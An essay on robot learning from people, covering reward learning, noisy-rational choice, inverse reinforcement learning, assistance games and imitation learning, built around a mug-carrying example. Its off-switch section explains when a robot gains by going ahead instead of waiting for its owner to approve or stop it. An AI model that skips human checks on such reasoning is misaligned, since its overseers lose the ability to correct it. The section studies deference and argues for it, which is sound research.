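# Do Robots Need an Explicit Model of the Person to Learn What People Want?

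## What a robot needs to know about a person's task

In robot learning from people, a robot learns a task from human behaviour, without anyone programming each movement. A person might show the robot the task, push its arm when it goes wrong, compare two attempts, give an instruction, or glance at the right object. A cue is anything a person does or says that carries information about the task they want done, whether or not they meant it to. Researchers agree that robots should use cues, but disagree about what a robot needs internally to use them well, and in particular whether some part of the system has to represent the person.

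### A mug, a laptop and a missing instruction

A robot arm is carrying a full mug of coffee across a desk to its owner. The shortest path runs over an open laptop. The owner has never said that the laptop matters, probably because most people would not think they had to. As the mug nears the keyboard, the owner reaches out and pushes the arm aside.

The laptop scene comes from *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), which used a real seven-jointed arm, and has become something of a standard test. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) used laptop avoidance as one of three tasks, along with staying close to the table and keeping a cup upright.

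The state is the full description of the situation at one moment: where the arm, mug, laptop and owner are, how far the mug leans, and how full it is. No robot has access to the full state, so it acts on observations, such as camera images and joint angles. (In the 2020 experiments, the robot got a simplified version, with 27 coordinates for the positions of its joints and nearby objects, plus the orientation of its hand.) A policy is a rule that maps what the robot observes to what it does. A demonstration is an example of the task that a person provides, for instance by guiding the arm around the laptop by hand.

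A reward function scores states or behaviours by how well they fit what the person wants. The traditional way to build one is out of features, which are measurable aspects of a task, such as the tilt of the mug or its distance from the laptop. Each feature gets a weight, and the robot adds up the weighted features along the whole path. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the straight path is 0.8 metres long and that 0.3 metres of it lie above the laptop, while a detour is 1.0 metre long and misses the laptop. If every metre of travel costs one point and every metre above the laptop costs a further $w$ points, then

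$$R_{\text{straight}} = -0.8 - 0.3w \qquad\qquad R_{\text{detour}} = -1.0$$

and the detour wins once $w$ is larger than about 0.67. Learning what the owner wants then comes down to estimating $w$ from things like the push. The right value will differ between people. Bobu and Peng (2022), in *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, give the case of one person who wants coffee as fast as possible whatever the mess, and another who would rather wait than have a spill.

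All this assumes that the robot has a laptop feature. If path length is its only feature, the robot can learn to like or dislike long paths, but the person pushed it because of the laptop. This problem is called misspecification, which means that the robot's model can't express the true reward. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) gives a less obvious example, in which an owner wants the cup kept away from the laptop only when the cup is open. The 2020 method has no input for whether a cup has a lid, so in the paper's tests it learned the same avoidance for open and closed cups.

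Even when a robot has the right features, a single push is weak evidence of what the person wants. The push that moved the mug away from the laptop also moved the arm away from the table edge, lengthened the path and changed the arm's posture, and any of these could be the reason for it. Ngui and colleagues demonstrated this problem by placing a harmless cup beside the laptop and teaching four learning methods through movements of the arm. All four learned to avoid the area around both objects instead of just the laptop. When the teacher moved the laptop and left the robot's path unchanged, one of the four came close to learning the correct preference. The researchers generated the teaching data themselves, so ordinary users might well do worse.

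### Copying the behaviour or finding the reason for it

A robot can learn from demonstrations in two ways. In imitation learning, it directly learns a policy that reproduces what the person did in each situation. In reward learning, it estimates the reward function behind the person's behaviour and then plans movements that score well on it. Reward learning from observed behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) write in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* that imitation captures a correlation between situations and actions, while a reward captures why a behaviour is desirable.

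The difference shows up under distribution shift, when the robot meets situations that differ from its training data. Suppose the laptop was on the left in every demonstration and the owner steered the mug to the right. A policy that always swings right reproduces those demonstrations perfectly, but if somebody puts the laptop on the right, the mug goes straight over it. A reward function that penalises closeness to the laptop would still give the correct detour, as long as the robot can locate the laptop.

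Reward learning doesn't solve the problem by itself, though. Bobu and colleagues point out that a flexible network trained to output a reward from raw coordinates can also learn the wrong pattern, and then fail far from the demonstrations. Unlike plain imitation, reward learning also needs an assumption about how people's actions relate to what they want.

Distribution shift is still a problem for current systems. In *Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kadam and Parsa (2026) survey 89 works on the networks that now dominate robot manipulation research. They review evidence that some models with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene.

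### Four things "representing the human" can mean

People on different sides of this debate often use the same words for different parts of a robot.

One candidate is a model of how the person decides. For the mug it would contain the owner's presumed goals (a dry laptop, coffee soon, no spill on the way) and a rule connecting goals to actions. The usual rule is noisy rationality, the assumption that people choose better options more often. With such a model the robot can reason backwards from the push. If the owner didn't care about the laptop, forcing the arm onto a longer path would only delay the coffee, so the push would be an odd thing to do; if the owner does care, it makes sense. The push therefore counts in favour of a high $w$. Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*, call this the theory-of-mind approach, borrowing the psychologists' term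 for the assumptions people make about how other minds work. (HRI is human-robot interaction.)

Predicting what a person will do next is different from knowing what they want. Swamy and colleagues built such a predictor for driving, as an alternative to the theory-of-mind model. It was a small neural network that took in the recent movements of two cars, their current state and the robot car's plan, and predicted the human driver's plan. They trained it on recorded behaviour without assuming that the driver wants anything, which makes it a black-box human model. In the desk example, such a model would predict that the person will reach for the robot's arm when the mug comes within some distance of the laptop. This would help the robot avoid hitting the person's hand, but the prediction doesn't include the reason for the reach, so on its own it gives the robot no grounds for planning a different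 path.

A robot can also represent what the person cares about in the task without modeling how the person makes decisions. For the mug, it could use a list of relevant quantities, namely horizontal distance to the laptop, tilt, and perhaps whether there is a lid. In *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023) start from findings in psychology that people attend to what matters for a task and ignore much of the rest. They treat the owner's task representation as a function that turns everything the owner sees into a few task-relevant quantities, and they want the robot's own representation to match it. (Cognitive scientists and neuroscientists study the same kind of match between minds, brains and networks. They call it "representational alignment", and Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) surveyed it in *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*.)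 The list of quantities determines which preferences the robot can learn, but not the weights on those quantities or what the owner will do next.

The last possibility is to have no separate part for the owner's wishes. One network maps camera images, and perhaps an instruction, to arm movements, and whatever it learns about those wishes is spread through its internal connections. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Assist*, trained such a system to help a person assemble a small chair. The robot had to fetch different bolts and a different screwdriver depending on whether the person had started on the seat or the back, without being told which. After 100 demonstrations, the stronger of their two models completed every step in ten test runs with a collaborator who was not in the training data. Their equations include the person's intent as a hidden variable, but no component of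 the network is dedicated to estimating it. A robot trained this way to carry mugs would steer around laptops because the demonstrated paths did.

The first three are explicit representations, meaning separate, identifiable parts of the system that somebody built or trained to stand for something. Any representation in the end-to-end network is implicit, learned only through training on the task. The explicit kinds overlap in practice. For example, the theory-of-mind model in Swamy and colleagues' study scores the driver's options as a weighted sum of features, so it needs some list of what drivers care about.

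### Learning a task and working next to someone

In the mug example, the robot has to find out that the laptop matters, and it has to avoid colliding with an owner who is reaching across the desk. These problems are easy to confuse, but Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, treats them separately. In the inference problem, the robot doesn't know the person's reward function and uses their behaviour as evidence about it. In the coordination problem, Dragan starts by assuming that the robot already has the reward function, and asks how the person will respond to the robot's actions.

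A robot can need to adopt a person's goals without having to coordinate with them, or the reverse. An owner could teach the robot about laptops and then leave the house, so that there is nobody to coordinate with. On a motorway, a robot car shouldn't adopt the goals of the driver in the next lane, but it badly needs to anticipate what that driver will do. Dragan points out that people in such cases react to the robot, so it can't treat them as moving obstacles. A car that only tries to stay out of everyone's way may never merge, but it can if it expects the other driver to brake a little. Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues (2017) stress in *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* that people also change over a longer time, because they adapt to the robot while it adapts to them.

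A robot can solve one of these problems without solving the other. Xu and colleagues' robot learned which tool to bring, but it sometimes started a handover before the person had put out a hand. They traced this to the way it plans movements in short batches. Some batches in the demonstrations began while the robot was waiting and ended with the handover under way, so the network learned to start handovers too early.

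The standard for a good model of the person also differs, because in coordination accuracy matters only as far as it leads to better decisions. Markkula (2022), in *Models of human behavior for human-robot interaction and automated driving*, recommends focusing modelling effort on the aspects of behaviour that most affect the success of the interaction. In an earlier version of their driving study, Swamy and colleagues found that most wrong predictions of the human driver still led the robot car to the correct plan, so they had to design a new task in which predictions mattered. Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, trained simulated robots with various artificial humans in motorway driving and object handover. They found that the standard measures of how closely an artificial human resembles real ones did not consistently predict how well the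 robot performed afterwards.

So a robot might need an explicit model of the person for one problem but not the other. My guess is that a fair amount of disagreement in this field comes from people generalising from the problem they work on.

### From hand-written features to end-to-end networks

Early reward learning relied on hand-written features. In Abbeel and Ng (2004) and Ziebart et al. (2008), the designer listed the aspects of the task that might matter, and the algorithm inferred their weights from demonstrations, on the assumption that the demonstrator was pursuing a goal more or less competently. By 2017 researchers were using the same approach to learn from people's physical pushes on a robot arm. Good features let these systems learn from very little data, but no designer could list everything that every user might care about.

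*Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) still inferred rewards but used a neural network in place of the hand-written list of features, at least for problems that fit on a regular grid. This method needed many varied demonstrations. Partly in response, Bobu and colleagues (2020) had the robot ask for help when it can't explain a push. The person then teaches it the missing feature directly, by moving the arm from above the laptop to a comfortable distance away.

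Robots then no longer had to infer rewards either. Kadam and Parsa identify RT-2 (2023) as the first vision-language-action model, a network pretrained on web images and text that outputs robot movements. *HWAM* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots, traces later development through the open-source OpenVLA to π0.5 (2025), which could manipulate objects in environments it had not trained in, and its successor π0.7 (2026). Most recent models have 3 to 7 billion parameters, and some proprietary ones can clean unfamiliar homes.

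These results have not settled the question. In January 2026 Kwok, Fernando and colleagues, in *Explicit World Models for Reliable Human-Robot Collaboration*, objected to the trend towards black-box control and called for robots that keep an explicit, shared record of the situation and of people's intentions. Five months later Xu and colleagues presented their chair-building robot as a step away from hand-designed modules for inferring intent.

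One view is that robots should model the person as an agent with goals and use that model to interpret the person's behaviour. Another is that robots can learn from data without a separate model of the person, provided the data are good and varied enough. A third is that robots should represent what the person cares about, because if the robot's task features don't match the person's (representation misalignment), whatever the robot learns from those features will be flawed.

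## The view that robots should model the person as an agent with goals

The researchers most closely associated with this view are Anca Dragan and her colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley. They start from the familiar idea that people do things for reasons. Their main claim is that a robot that assumes this needs much less data to work out what people intend. In her talk *An Optimization-Centric Theory of Mind for Human-Robot Interaction*, Dragan pictures all possible ways of behaving as a large region, with the ways people really behave as a small patch inside it. A learner with no assumptions has to search the whole region. Assuming that people pursue goals shrinks the search to a much smaller area, which ideally still covers the patch.

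### What the assumption saves

Suppose the owner's desk in the mug example has ten possible layouts, and in each one the arm can either go straight over the laptop or take a detour. A policy picks one path for each layout, so there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ policies. Now assume the owner trades off a shorter path against avoiding the laptop using a single weight $w$. Each layout then has a tipping point, the value of $w$ above which the detour is worthwhile (about 0.67 in the earlier layout). The owner prefers the detour in every layout whose tipping point is below their $w$ and the straight path in the rest. If the ten tipping points all differ, this assumption leaves only 11 of the 1,024 policies.

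The robot also learns more from each observation. An owner who takes the detour at a tipping point of 0.67 should take it wherever the tipping point is lower, including on desks the robot has never seen. A black-box model could learn the same pattern from enough examples, but it doesn't initially favour those 11 policies.

People seem to interpret each other in a similar way. *Expectations of efficient actions bias social perception*, a replication study, reports that people see a movement in terms of the goal behind it and the obstacles in its path. This helps because the movement alone is often ambiguous. Someone might wave as a greeting or to get attention. Cognitive scientists model this as inverse planning, which *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* describes in two steps. A forward model simulates how a roughly rational person with certain beliefs and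 wants would act. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence, then works backwards from an action to the beliefs and wants that probably caused it. Such models can closely match human observers' judgements, and even one action can be enough to shift those judgements.

This evidence is about observers, though, and people could be wrong to see each other as goal-seekers. A robot also doesn't have to learn the way people do. The Berkeley case depends more on whether the assumption that people pursue goals is accurate enough to be useful, and judging that requires a precise version of the assumption.

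### The noisy-rational choice rule

A perfectly rational person would always pick the option with the highest reward. A robot that assumed this would run into trouble the first time its owner slipped, because no reward function might fit all of the owner's behaviour. Noisy rationality allows for such slips. If $r_\theta(c)$ is the reward of option $c$ for a person with reward weights $\theta$, then

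$$P(c \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\beta r_\theta(c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\beta r_\theta(c')}}$$

where the sum runs over all the options the person had, and $\beta$ sets how reliably they choose well.

*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) traces this formula to Luce's axiom of choice, from mathematical psychology, which is one of two common ways to derive it. The axiom implies that every option has some positive desirability, and that people choose it with a probability equal to its share of the total desirability. Rewards can be negative but desirabilities can't, so the derivation makes desirability an exponential function of reward, which gives the formula.

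The other derivation comes from Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. They begin with Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for options that are good enough, and they model such a person as someone whose average reward falls short of the best available by some amount $\varepsilon$. Many different patterns of choice have that same average. To avoid building in anything further, they take the pattern with the highest entropy, meaning the one that spreads the choices most evenly while keeping the average where it should be. For a finite set of options with probabilities $p_c$, this means maximising $-\sum_c p_c \log p_c$ subject to

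$$\sum_c p_c\, r_c = r_{\max} - \varepsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_c p_c = 1.$$

Give the first constraint a multiplier $\beta$ and the second a multiplier $\lambda$, and set the derivative with respect to each $p_c$ to zero:

$$-\log p_c - 1 + \beta r_c + \lambda = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p_c = e^{\lambda - 1}\, e^{\beta r_c}.$$

The factor $e^{\lambda-1}$ is the same for every option and only makes the probabilities add up to one, so the rest of the expression gives the choice rule. This rule is the least committal guess for a robot that knows how far people fall short on average and nothing else about their mistakes, but the derivation doesn't show that people choose this way.

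It also explains what $\beta$ is. Each shortfall $\varepsilon$ corresponds to exactly one $\beta$, and a larger shortfall means a smaller $\beta$. As $\beta$ grows towards infinity, the person approaches perfect rationality. When $\beta$ is zero they choose at random, and when it is negative they tend to pick the worst option. $\beta$ is meaningful only relative to the units of reward, since doubling every reward and halving $\beta$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

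### One push, two explanations

Suppose the robot considers two explanations of its owner and starts by giving each a probability of one half. Under "cares about the laptop", a path loses one point per metre travelled and four per metre over the laptop, so the straight path scores −2 and the detour −1. Under "cares about speed", a path loses five points per metre travelled and the laptop doesn't matter, so the straight path scores −4 and the detour −5. The owner therefore prefers the detour by one point under the first explanation and the straight path by one point under the second.

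The owner now chooses the long path. With a difference of one point between two options, the choice rule gives the better option a probability of $1/(1+e^{-\beta})$. At $\beta = 2$ this is 0.88, so an owner who cares about the laptop takes the detour 88% of the time and one who cares about speed takes it 12% of the time. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{laptop} \mid \text{long path}) = \frac{0.88 \times 0.5}{0.88 \times 0.5 + 0.12 \times 0.5} = 0.88.$$

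At $\beta = 0.5$, the same choice raises the robot's posterior to only 0.62, because the robot assumes the owner makes more mistakes. If the owner chooses the long path a second time, the posterior rises to 0.98 at the higher $\beta$ and 0.73 at $\beta = 0.5$.

In this example, every choice of the long path multiplies the odds in favour of "laptop" by $e^{\beta}$. A robot that assumes $\beta = 0.5$ needs eight such choices to become as sure as a robot that assumes $\beta = 2$ is after two. If the owner is in fact erratic, the second robot becomes sure too soon, whereas a careful owner has to make more choices than necessary to teach the first.

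Dragan calls $\beta$ a "hacky hyperparameter", a number that designers set by hand, and proposes that the robot infer it together with the reward. Suppose the robot also starts with equal probability on $\beta = 2$ and $\beta = 0.5$. After two long paths, it gives the higher value a probability of 0.60, since the owner looks consistent. If the owner then takes the short path, that probability falls to 0.31, and the probability of "cares about the laptop" falls from 0.88 to 0.70. A robot with $\beta$ fixed at 2 would give "cares about the laptop" a probability of 0.88 after the same three paths. Dragan treats a low inferred $\beta$ as a warning that the model may be wrong. When a person's behavior appears very bad to the robot, the robot should consider that it has misunderstood what they are doing.

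She also argues that many apparent mistakes are reasonable given what the person believes. Someone might push the arm too hard because they think it is heavier than it is. The robot can infer the person's mistaken idea of the physics alongside the reward. Similar extensions could cover people who are still learning, can't plan far ahead, or dislike risk. These extensions make the assumption of goals much more flexible than the bare formula, but each one loses some of the savings. A robot can also still learn the wrong thing from someone whose behaviour its model can't represent.

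The bare formula is known to handle similar options poorly. Bobu and colleagues recruited 80 people online and asked them to choose a route across a small grid with an obstacle in the middle. When there was one good route on each side, 47.5% of participants who picked a good route went left. Other participants saw the same grid with two more routes on the right, just as short as the first and much like it. The choice rule gives each extra route its own share of the probability, so it predicts that 23% would go left, but 41% did. Bobu and colleagues' modified rule, which reduces the weight of any path with many near-copies, predicted 47.5%. That was statistically compatible with the result, though this group had only 37 people.

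The weakness matters for a robot arm because its possible paths vary continuously, and some regions contain many more paths than others. When a person chooses a path from a sparse region, a robot that uses the plain rule can mistake that choice for a strong preference.

### Inverse reinforcement learning, step by step

Two paths are easy to compare, but a real arm can move in endless ways and the weights can take any value. Inverse reinforcement learning is the general method for this. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm from 2004, as Nikolaidis, Gu and colleagues (2014), in *Efficient Model Learning for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, set it out, repeatedly guesses a reward function, plans with it, and compares the result with what the person did. Here is how it runs on the mug, if the possible paths are the straight one, the detour, and a pointless 2.0-metre loop around the desk:

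1. Summarise the demonstrations by their features. The owner always shows the detour, so the average is 1.0 metre of travel and 0 metres above the laptop.
2. Start with any policy and summarise it the same way. The straight path has 0.8 metres of travel and 0.3 above the laptop.
3. Guess weights that favour the owner's behaviour over the robot's. The differences are +0.2 and −0.3, which become +0.55 and −0.83 after scaling. For now, the robot treats travel as a good thing, because the owner travelled further than it did.
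4. Plan the best behaviour for those weights, which is the 2.0-metre loop.
5. Find the blend of all policies so far that comes closest to the owner's features, and take new weights from the remaining gap. The best blend is about 78% straight path and 22% loop. The new weights are −0.24 for travel and −0.97 for the laptop.

With these weights the best path is the detour. Its features match the owner's, so the algorithm stops.

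The final weights make a metre above the laptop four times as bad as a metre of travel. But any ratio above 0.67 would have produced the same detour, so infinitely many reward functions fit the demonstrations. Early methods chose one of them by a rule of thumb. From 2007 onwards, researchers combined inverse reinforcement learning with noisy rationality, which lets the robot rank the candidates, although the ambiguity remains. An owner with a ratio of 0.7 would find the two paths nearly equal and take the detour only about half the time, even at $\beta = 2$. One with a ratio of 4 would take it 88% of the time. Repeated detours are therefore evidence for the higher ratio.

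This version needs more computation because the denominator of the choice rule includes every path the person could have shown. As Jeon and colleagues note, the full calculation is often infeasible, so practical systems approximate it or find only the most likely reward function.

### Sharing a reward that only the person knows

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found two faults with using inverse reinforcement learning to make robots helpful. First, a robot shouldn't simply adopt the reward it infers. If it learns from someone's morning routine that they want coffee, it should bring them coffee, not want coffee itself. Second, inverse reinforcement learning assumes the person acts as if nobody were watching, but making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone how to make it. A good teacher would explain the steps, point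 out where the spare beans are, and let the learner try.

Their alternative is a game with two players, now usually called an assistance game. A set of reward weights $\theta$ is drawn at the start, and only the person sees it. At each step, both players see the state, choose actions and receive the same reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, where $s$ is the state, $a^H$ is the person's action and $a^R$ is the robot's action. The robot starts with a probability distribution over $\theta$ and updates it as it watches the person. It gets no reward for completing a task the person didn't want done, so its best plan is to find out what they want, to the extent that this affects what it should do.

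In the paper's example, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. The person values a paperclip at $\theta$ and a staple at $1-\theta$, for some $\theta$ between 0 and 1. The person goes first and makes two items. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta = 0.49$, so the person slightly prefers staples. Someone who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02 to them. The robot would take this as a sign that they like staples and make 90 more, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, they lose 0.02 on their own turn, but the robot learns that they care about both and makes 50 of each, worth 50. In the best joint solution, the person makes one of each whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55.

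So the person has a reason to teach, even though the game has no separate reward for teaching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested the idea in simulation, with a robot learning which parts of a grid were valuable. They drew 500 random sets of reward weights and compared demonstrations that maximised reward with demonstrations chosen to be informative. The robot estimated the rewards better and behaved better after the informative demonstrations. However, the simulated teacher knew exactly which learning algorithm the robot used, which no ordinary user would know.

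Solving the game also takes a lot of computation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed in 2016 that the best joint plan depends on the past only through the current state and the robot's beliefs about $\theta$, which makes the problem easier than most games with hidden information. But their approach assumes that somebody can settle both players' strategies in advance, which they acknowledge isn't feasible with real people. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cut the computation by an exponential factor and dropped the requirement that the person be rational. In the larger games they could then solve, the simulated person still taught and the robot still interpreted the person's actions as teaching.

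### Why the robot should wait for an answer

The same argument gives the robot a reason to check before acting. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studied a robot that could carry out a plan immediately, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait while the person decides whether to stop it.

Suppose the robot is about to carry the mug along the straight path. It thinks there is a 70% chance that this is worth +1 to the owner and a 30% chance that it is worth −2. Acting immediately has an expected value of $0.7 - 0.6 = 0.1$, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits and the owner is perfectly rational, the owner allows the good plan and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.7. Waiting is worth less if the owner is fallible, but still about 0.61 at $\beta = 2$ and 0.27 at $\beta = 0.5$. (The original paper defines $\beta$ the other way round,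 with 0 as perfectly rational.) The robot does better by going ahead only when the owner's answers are close to random.

This result depends on the robot's uncertainty. If the robot were certain that the plan was worth +1, acting would be worth 1 and waiting for an owner with $\beta = 2$ would be worth 0.88, because the owner would sometimes stop it by mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) has a similar result for a version where the person first signals their preferences and the robot estimates their utility from the signal. If the person is boundedly rational, the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

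A robot shouldn't always defer to the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car is better able to choose the right action than the toddler is, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch. The basic game also leaves out the burden that asking places on the person. An owner who has to approve every movement of the arm might find it easier to carry the mug themselves.

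The most relevant result here concerns a robot that treats its owner as part of the environment. If it predicts that the owner will stop it a fixed share of the time, whatever the plan is worth to them, waiting brings only a fraction of the 0.1 it would get by acting, so it never gains by waiting. A stop is useful to the robot only if it believes that people are more likely to stop bad plans than good ones, and that belief is a very simple model of the person. The result holds for a robot that chooses its actions by calculating expected reward. It doesn't rule out training a robot to pause without that calculation.

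### Sorting people into types

Inferring a full set of weights for every new person takes time, which is a problem in workplaces where people come and go. Nikolaidis and colleagues observed in 2014 that although there may be many ways to do a shared job, teams tend to use only a few. Their robot therefore learns a small number of human types in advance and works out which type each new partner belongs to.

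They tested this on a job in which a person places screws in three positions and a robot drills them. During training, the person and robot swapped roles so that each of the 18 participants could show how they wanted the drilling done. An algorithm then grouped the recorded sequences by how each action tended to follow the one before. It chose the number of groups using a standard criterion that penalises extra ones, and found two groups. "Safe" people wanted every screw in place before any drilling began, while "efficient" people wanted the robot to drill each screw as soon as they had placed it. Inverse reinforcement learning then gave each group its own reward function.

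When a new partner arrives, the robot treats their type as a hidden variable. It can observe the task's progress but has only a probability for each type, and it plans its actions using both. For each participant in turn, the researchers trained the system on the other 17 and compared the type it assigned to the remaining person with a human expert's label. The two matched 96.5% of the time, which the researchers attributed to how clearly the two types differed in this task.

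They also compared the method with an earlier one that learned a separate model of each individual. The two did equally well as long as people repeated what they had demonstrated. When people departed from their demonstrations, only the individual models got worse, since each type's reward function was learned from everyone in the group. But the departures were simulated, because the real participants rarely made any.

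In a second task, a robot held a box while a person refinished its two sides, and the robot estimated from the person's movements which side they wanted first. In one run, the person started towards the right and then turned left. The robot held still until its estimate was fairly certain, then moved the box to the left. Waiting helps here for the same reason as in the off-switch game. In their 2017 overview, Nikolaidis and colleagues report that participants felt the robot anticipated their actions, and that when the robot's positions were complex, participants finished faster than when they specified its actions by hand.

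The method is only partly a theory-of-mind model. The grouping step counts which actions follow which, without assuming that people have goals. The robot models goals only when it learns a reward for each group. The method also has no category for a person who fits neither type.

### A record that the person can check

In all these systems, the robot represents the person as probabilities over weights or types. The person can influence these probabilities by acting but cannot directly inspect them or object to them. The shared record that Kwok and colleagues call for in their position paper would be open to both the person and the robot.

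They borrow the idea of common ground from research on language, where it means the shared understanding that lets people cooperate without spelling everything out. In their view, a robot's reliability depends on what the people around it want and expect, so nobody can fully establish it in advance. The robot and the person have to build a shared picture of the task as they go, using speech, gaze, gestures and context. They call the record of this picture an explicit world model, and it commits the robot to a particular interpretation of what is going on. On the desk, the record might state that the laptop is open and that the owner wants the mug on the far side. If the laptop is in fact an old one that the owner is throwing away, the owner could correct just the entry about the laptop.

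Dragan argues for explicit models mainly because assuming goals lets a robot learn from less data, whereas Kwok and colleagues do so because they want the robot to resolve ambiguity together with the person. They don't commit to noisy rationality or any other formula for how people choose.

Kwok and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal faces an old difficulty. Earlier systems with explicit world models relied on handwritten symbols and rules, which could not handle the complexity of real environments. They hope newer hybrid systems can do better, citing one in which a language model proposes general rules from experience and a logic program checks them. A robot's record would have to be simple enough to update in real time but detailed enough to capture how people interact. Kwok and colleagues review earlier work and call for more research, but they report no experiment and don't compare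 a robot that keeps such a record with one that a single network controls from end to end.

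## The view that robots can learn from data without a separate model of the person

Somebody has to design an explicit model of the owner. In the mug example, the designer has to choose the features, the rule for how people make choices and the value of $\beta$, and then write software that turns a camera image of a reaching arm into "the owner prefers the detour". Robots for shared assembly work often have the same structure, with one module that estimates what the person intends and another that plans movements around them. Xu and colleagues accept that such systems can be highly effective, but object that each one takes a lot of expertise to build and doesn't carry over easily to the next job. For example, a module that recognises whether someone has started on the seat or the back of a chair won't help a robot work with someone assembling a radio.

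The alternative is to record a person and a robot doing the job together, then train one network to reproduce what the robot did. The main argument is that the recordings already contain the relevant information about the person. If the right action depends on what the person is holding, the network has to use that information to predict the action well, and otherwise it can ignore it. Nobody has to list the relevant cues in advance. The robot also avoids making predictions that don't affect its actions, and Swamy and colleagues' driving study suggests there are many of these.

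Explicit models also need either assumptions or data. Zhang and Soh (2023), in *Large Language Models as Zero-Shot Human Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, point out that handcrafted models of people rely on strong assumptions, while black-box predictors typically need large amounts of human interaction data, which is difficult and costly to collect. An end-to-end network also needs such data, so the case for it depends partly on how much it needs.

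Researchers have tried a similar approach in driving, with systems that learn good manoeuvres by trial and error without predicting what the other driver will do. But most of the recent evidence comes from robot arms that learn by imitation.

### Why small copying errors grow

Behaviour cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning, trains the policy on pairs of situations and actions from the demonstrations until its actions in those situations are close to the person's. Its weakness, as Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, is that the training situations come from the person's behaviour, but in use they come from the robot's own. If the arm drifts two centimetres off the demonstrated path, no demonstration shows what to do from there, so the next action is likely to be worse and to take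 the mug further off course.

If the policy errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations the demonstrator met, it can make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps. The square appears because the robot has about $T$ chances to leave those situations, and may then keep making mistakes for all the steps that remain. A robot that makes ten decisions a second for five and a half minutes makes 3,300 in all. With an error rate of one in a thousand, it will make about three mistakes if it recovers from each one immediately, but about 2,300 on average if it never recovers from the first.

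Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The robot tries the task with its current policy, the expert gives the correct action for each situation the robot reached, and the robot retrains on all the data collected so far. After enough rounds, the expected number of mistakes grows in proportion to $T$ instead of $T^2$, provided the expert could quickly recover from the robot's errors. Otherwise the advantage can disappear, and *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that in the worst case DAgger can't beat behaviour cloning. DAgger also demands a lot of an owner, who would have to watch the arm carry the mug towards the laptop and keep saying where the arm should have gone.

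*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that when a robot learns by copying and its actions are continuous, like a joint angle, its errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems that look harmless. For example, an error that grows by 5% at each step is about 130 times as large after 100 steps. Errors grow much more slowly when a system learns to predict words or other items from a fixed list.

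Reward learning has an advantage here. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) lists inverse reinforcement learning among the known remedies, at least for a robot that knows how its actions change the world. Such a robot has a score for every position, so it can plan its way back from one that no demonstration covered.

Most current imitation systems instead address the problem by predicting several actions at once. *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) popularised this method, called action chunking, with a cheap two-armed robot for delicate jobs such as slotting in a battery. The robot looks once, generates a short sequence of movements, carries out some or all of it, and looks again. If it carries out eight actions per look, the 3,300 decisions become about 410.

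Having fewer decisions only partly explains why chunks help. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) showed that chunks can prevent errors from growing exponentially when the system is stable, meaning that the effects of a small disturbance fade by themselves. Robot arms are often stable in this sense because a fast low-level controller keeps pulling the hand towards the position the policy commands. A policy that reacts at every step can feed its own small errors into its next action and amplify them, whereas a chunk gives them time to fade. In unstable systems, no method that only copies ordinary demonstrations can avoid exponential growth in errors. For these systems, Zhang and colleagues recommend adding random disturbances while the expert demonstrates, so that the data include recoveries.

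Their mathematics assumes a system that always responds to the same action in the same way. People don't always do that, and a robot doesn't react to the person beside it while it is carrying out a chunk of actions.

### How a vision-language-action model learns

A vision-language-action model is a behaviour-cloning policy that developers usually build from a vision-language model, a network already trained on images and text. They add a part that outputs movements and train the whole model on demonstrations of many different manipulation tasks. Whoever wants the robot to do a particular job then fine-tunes the model on demonstrations of that job. The model takes in images, an instruction and the state of the robot's own body (*ATA*, 2026).

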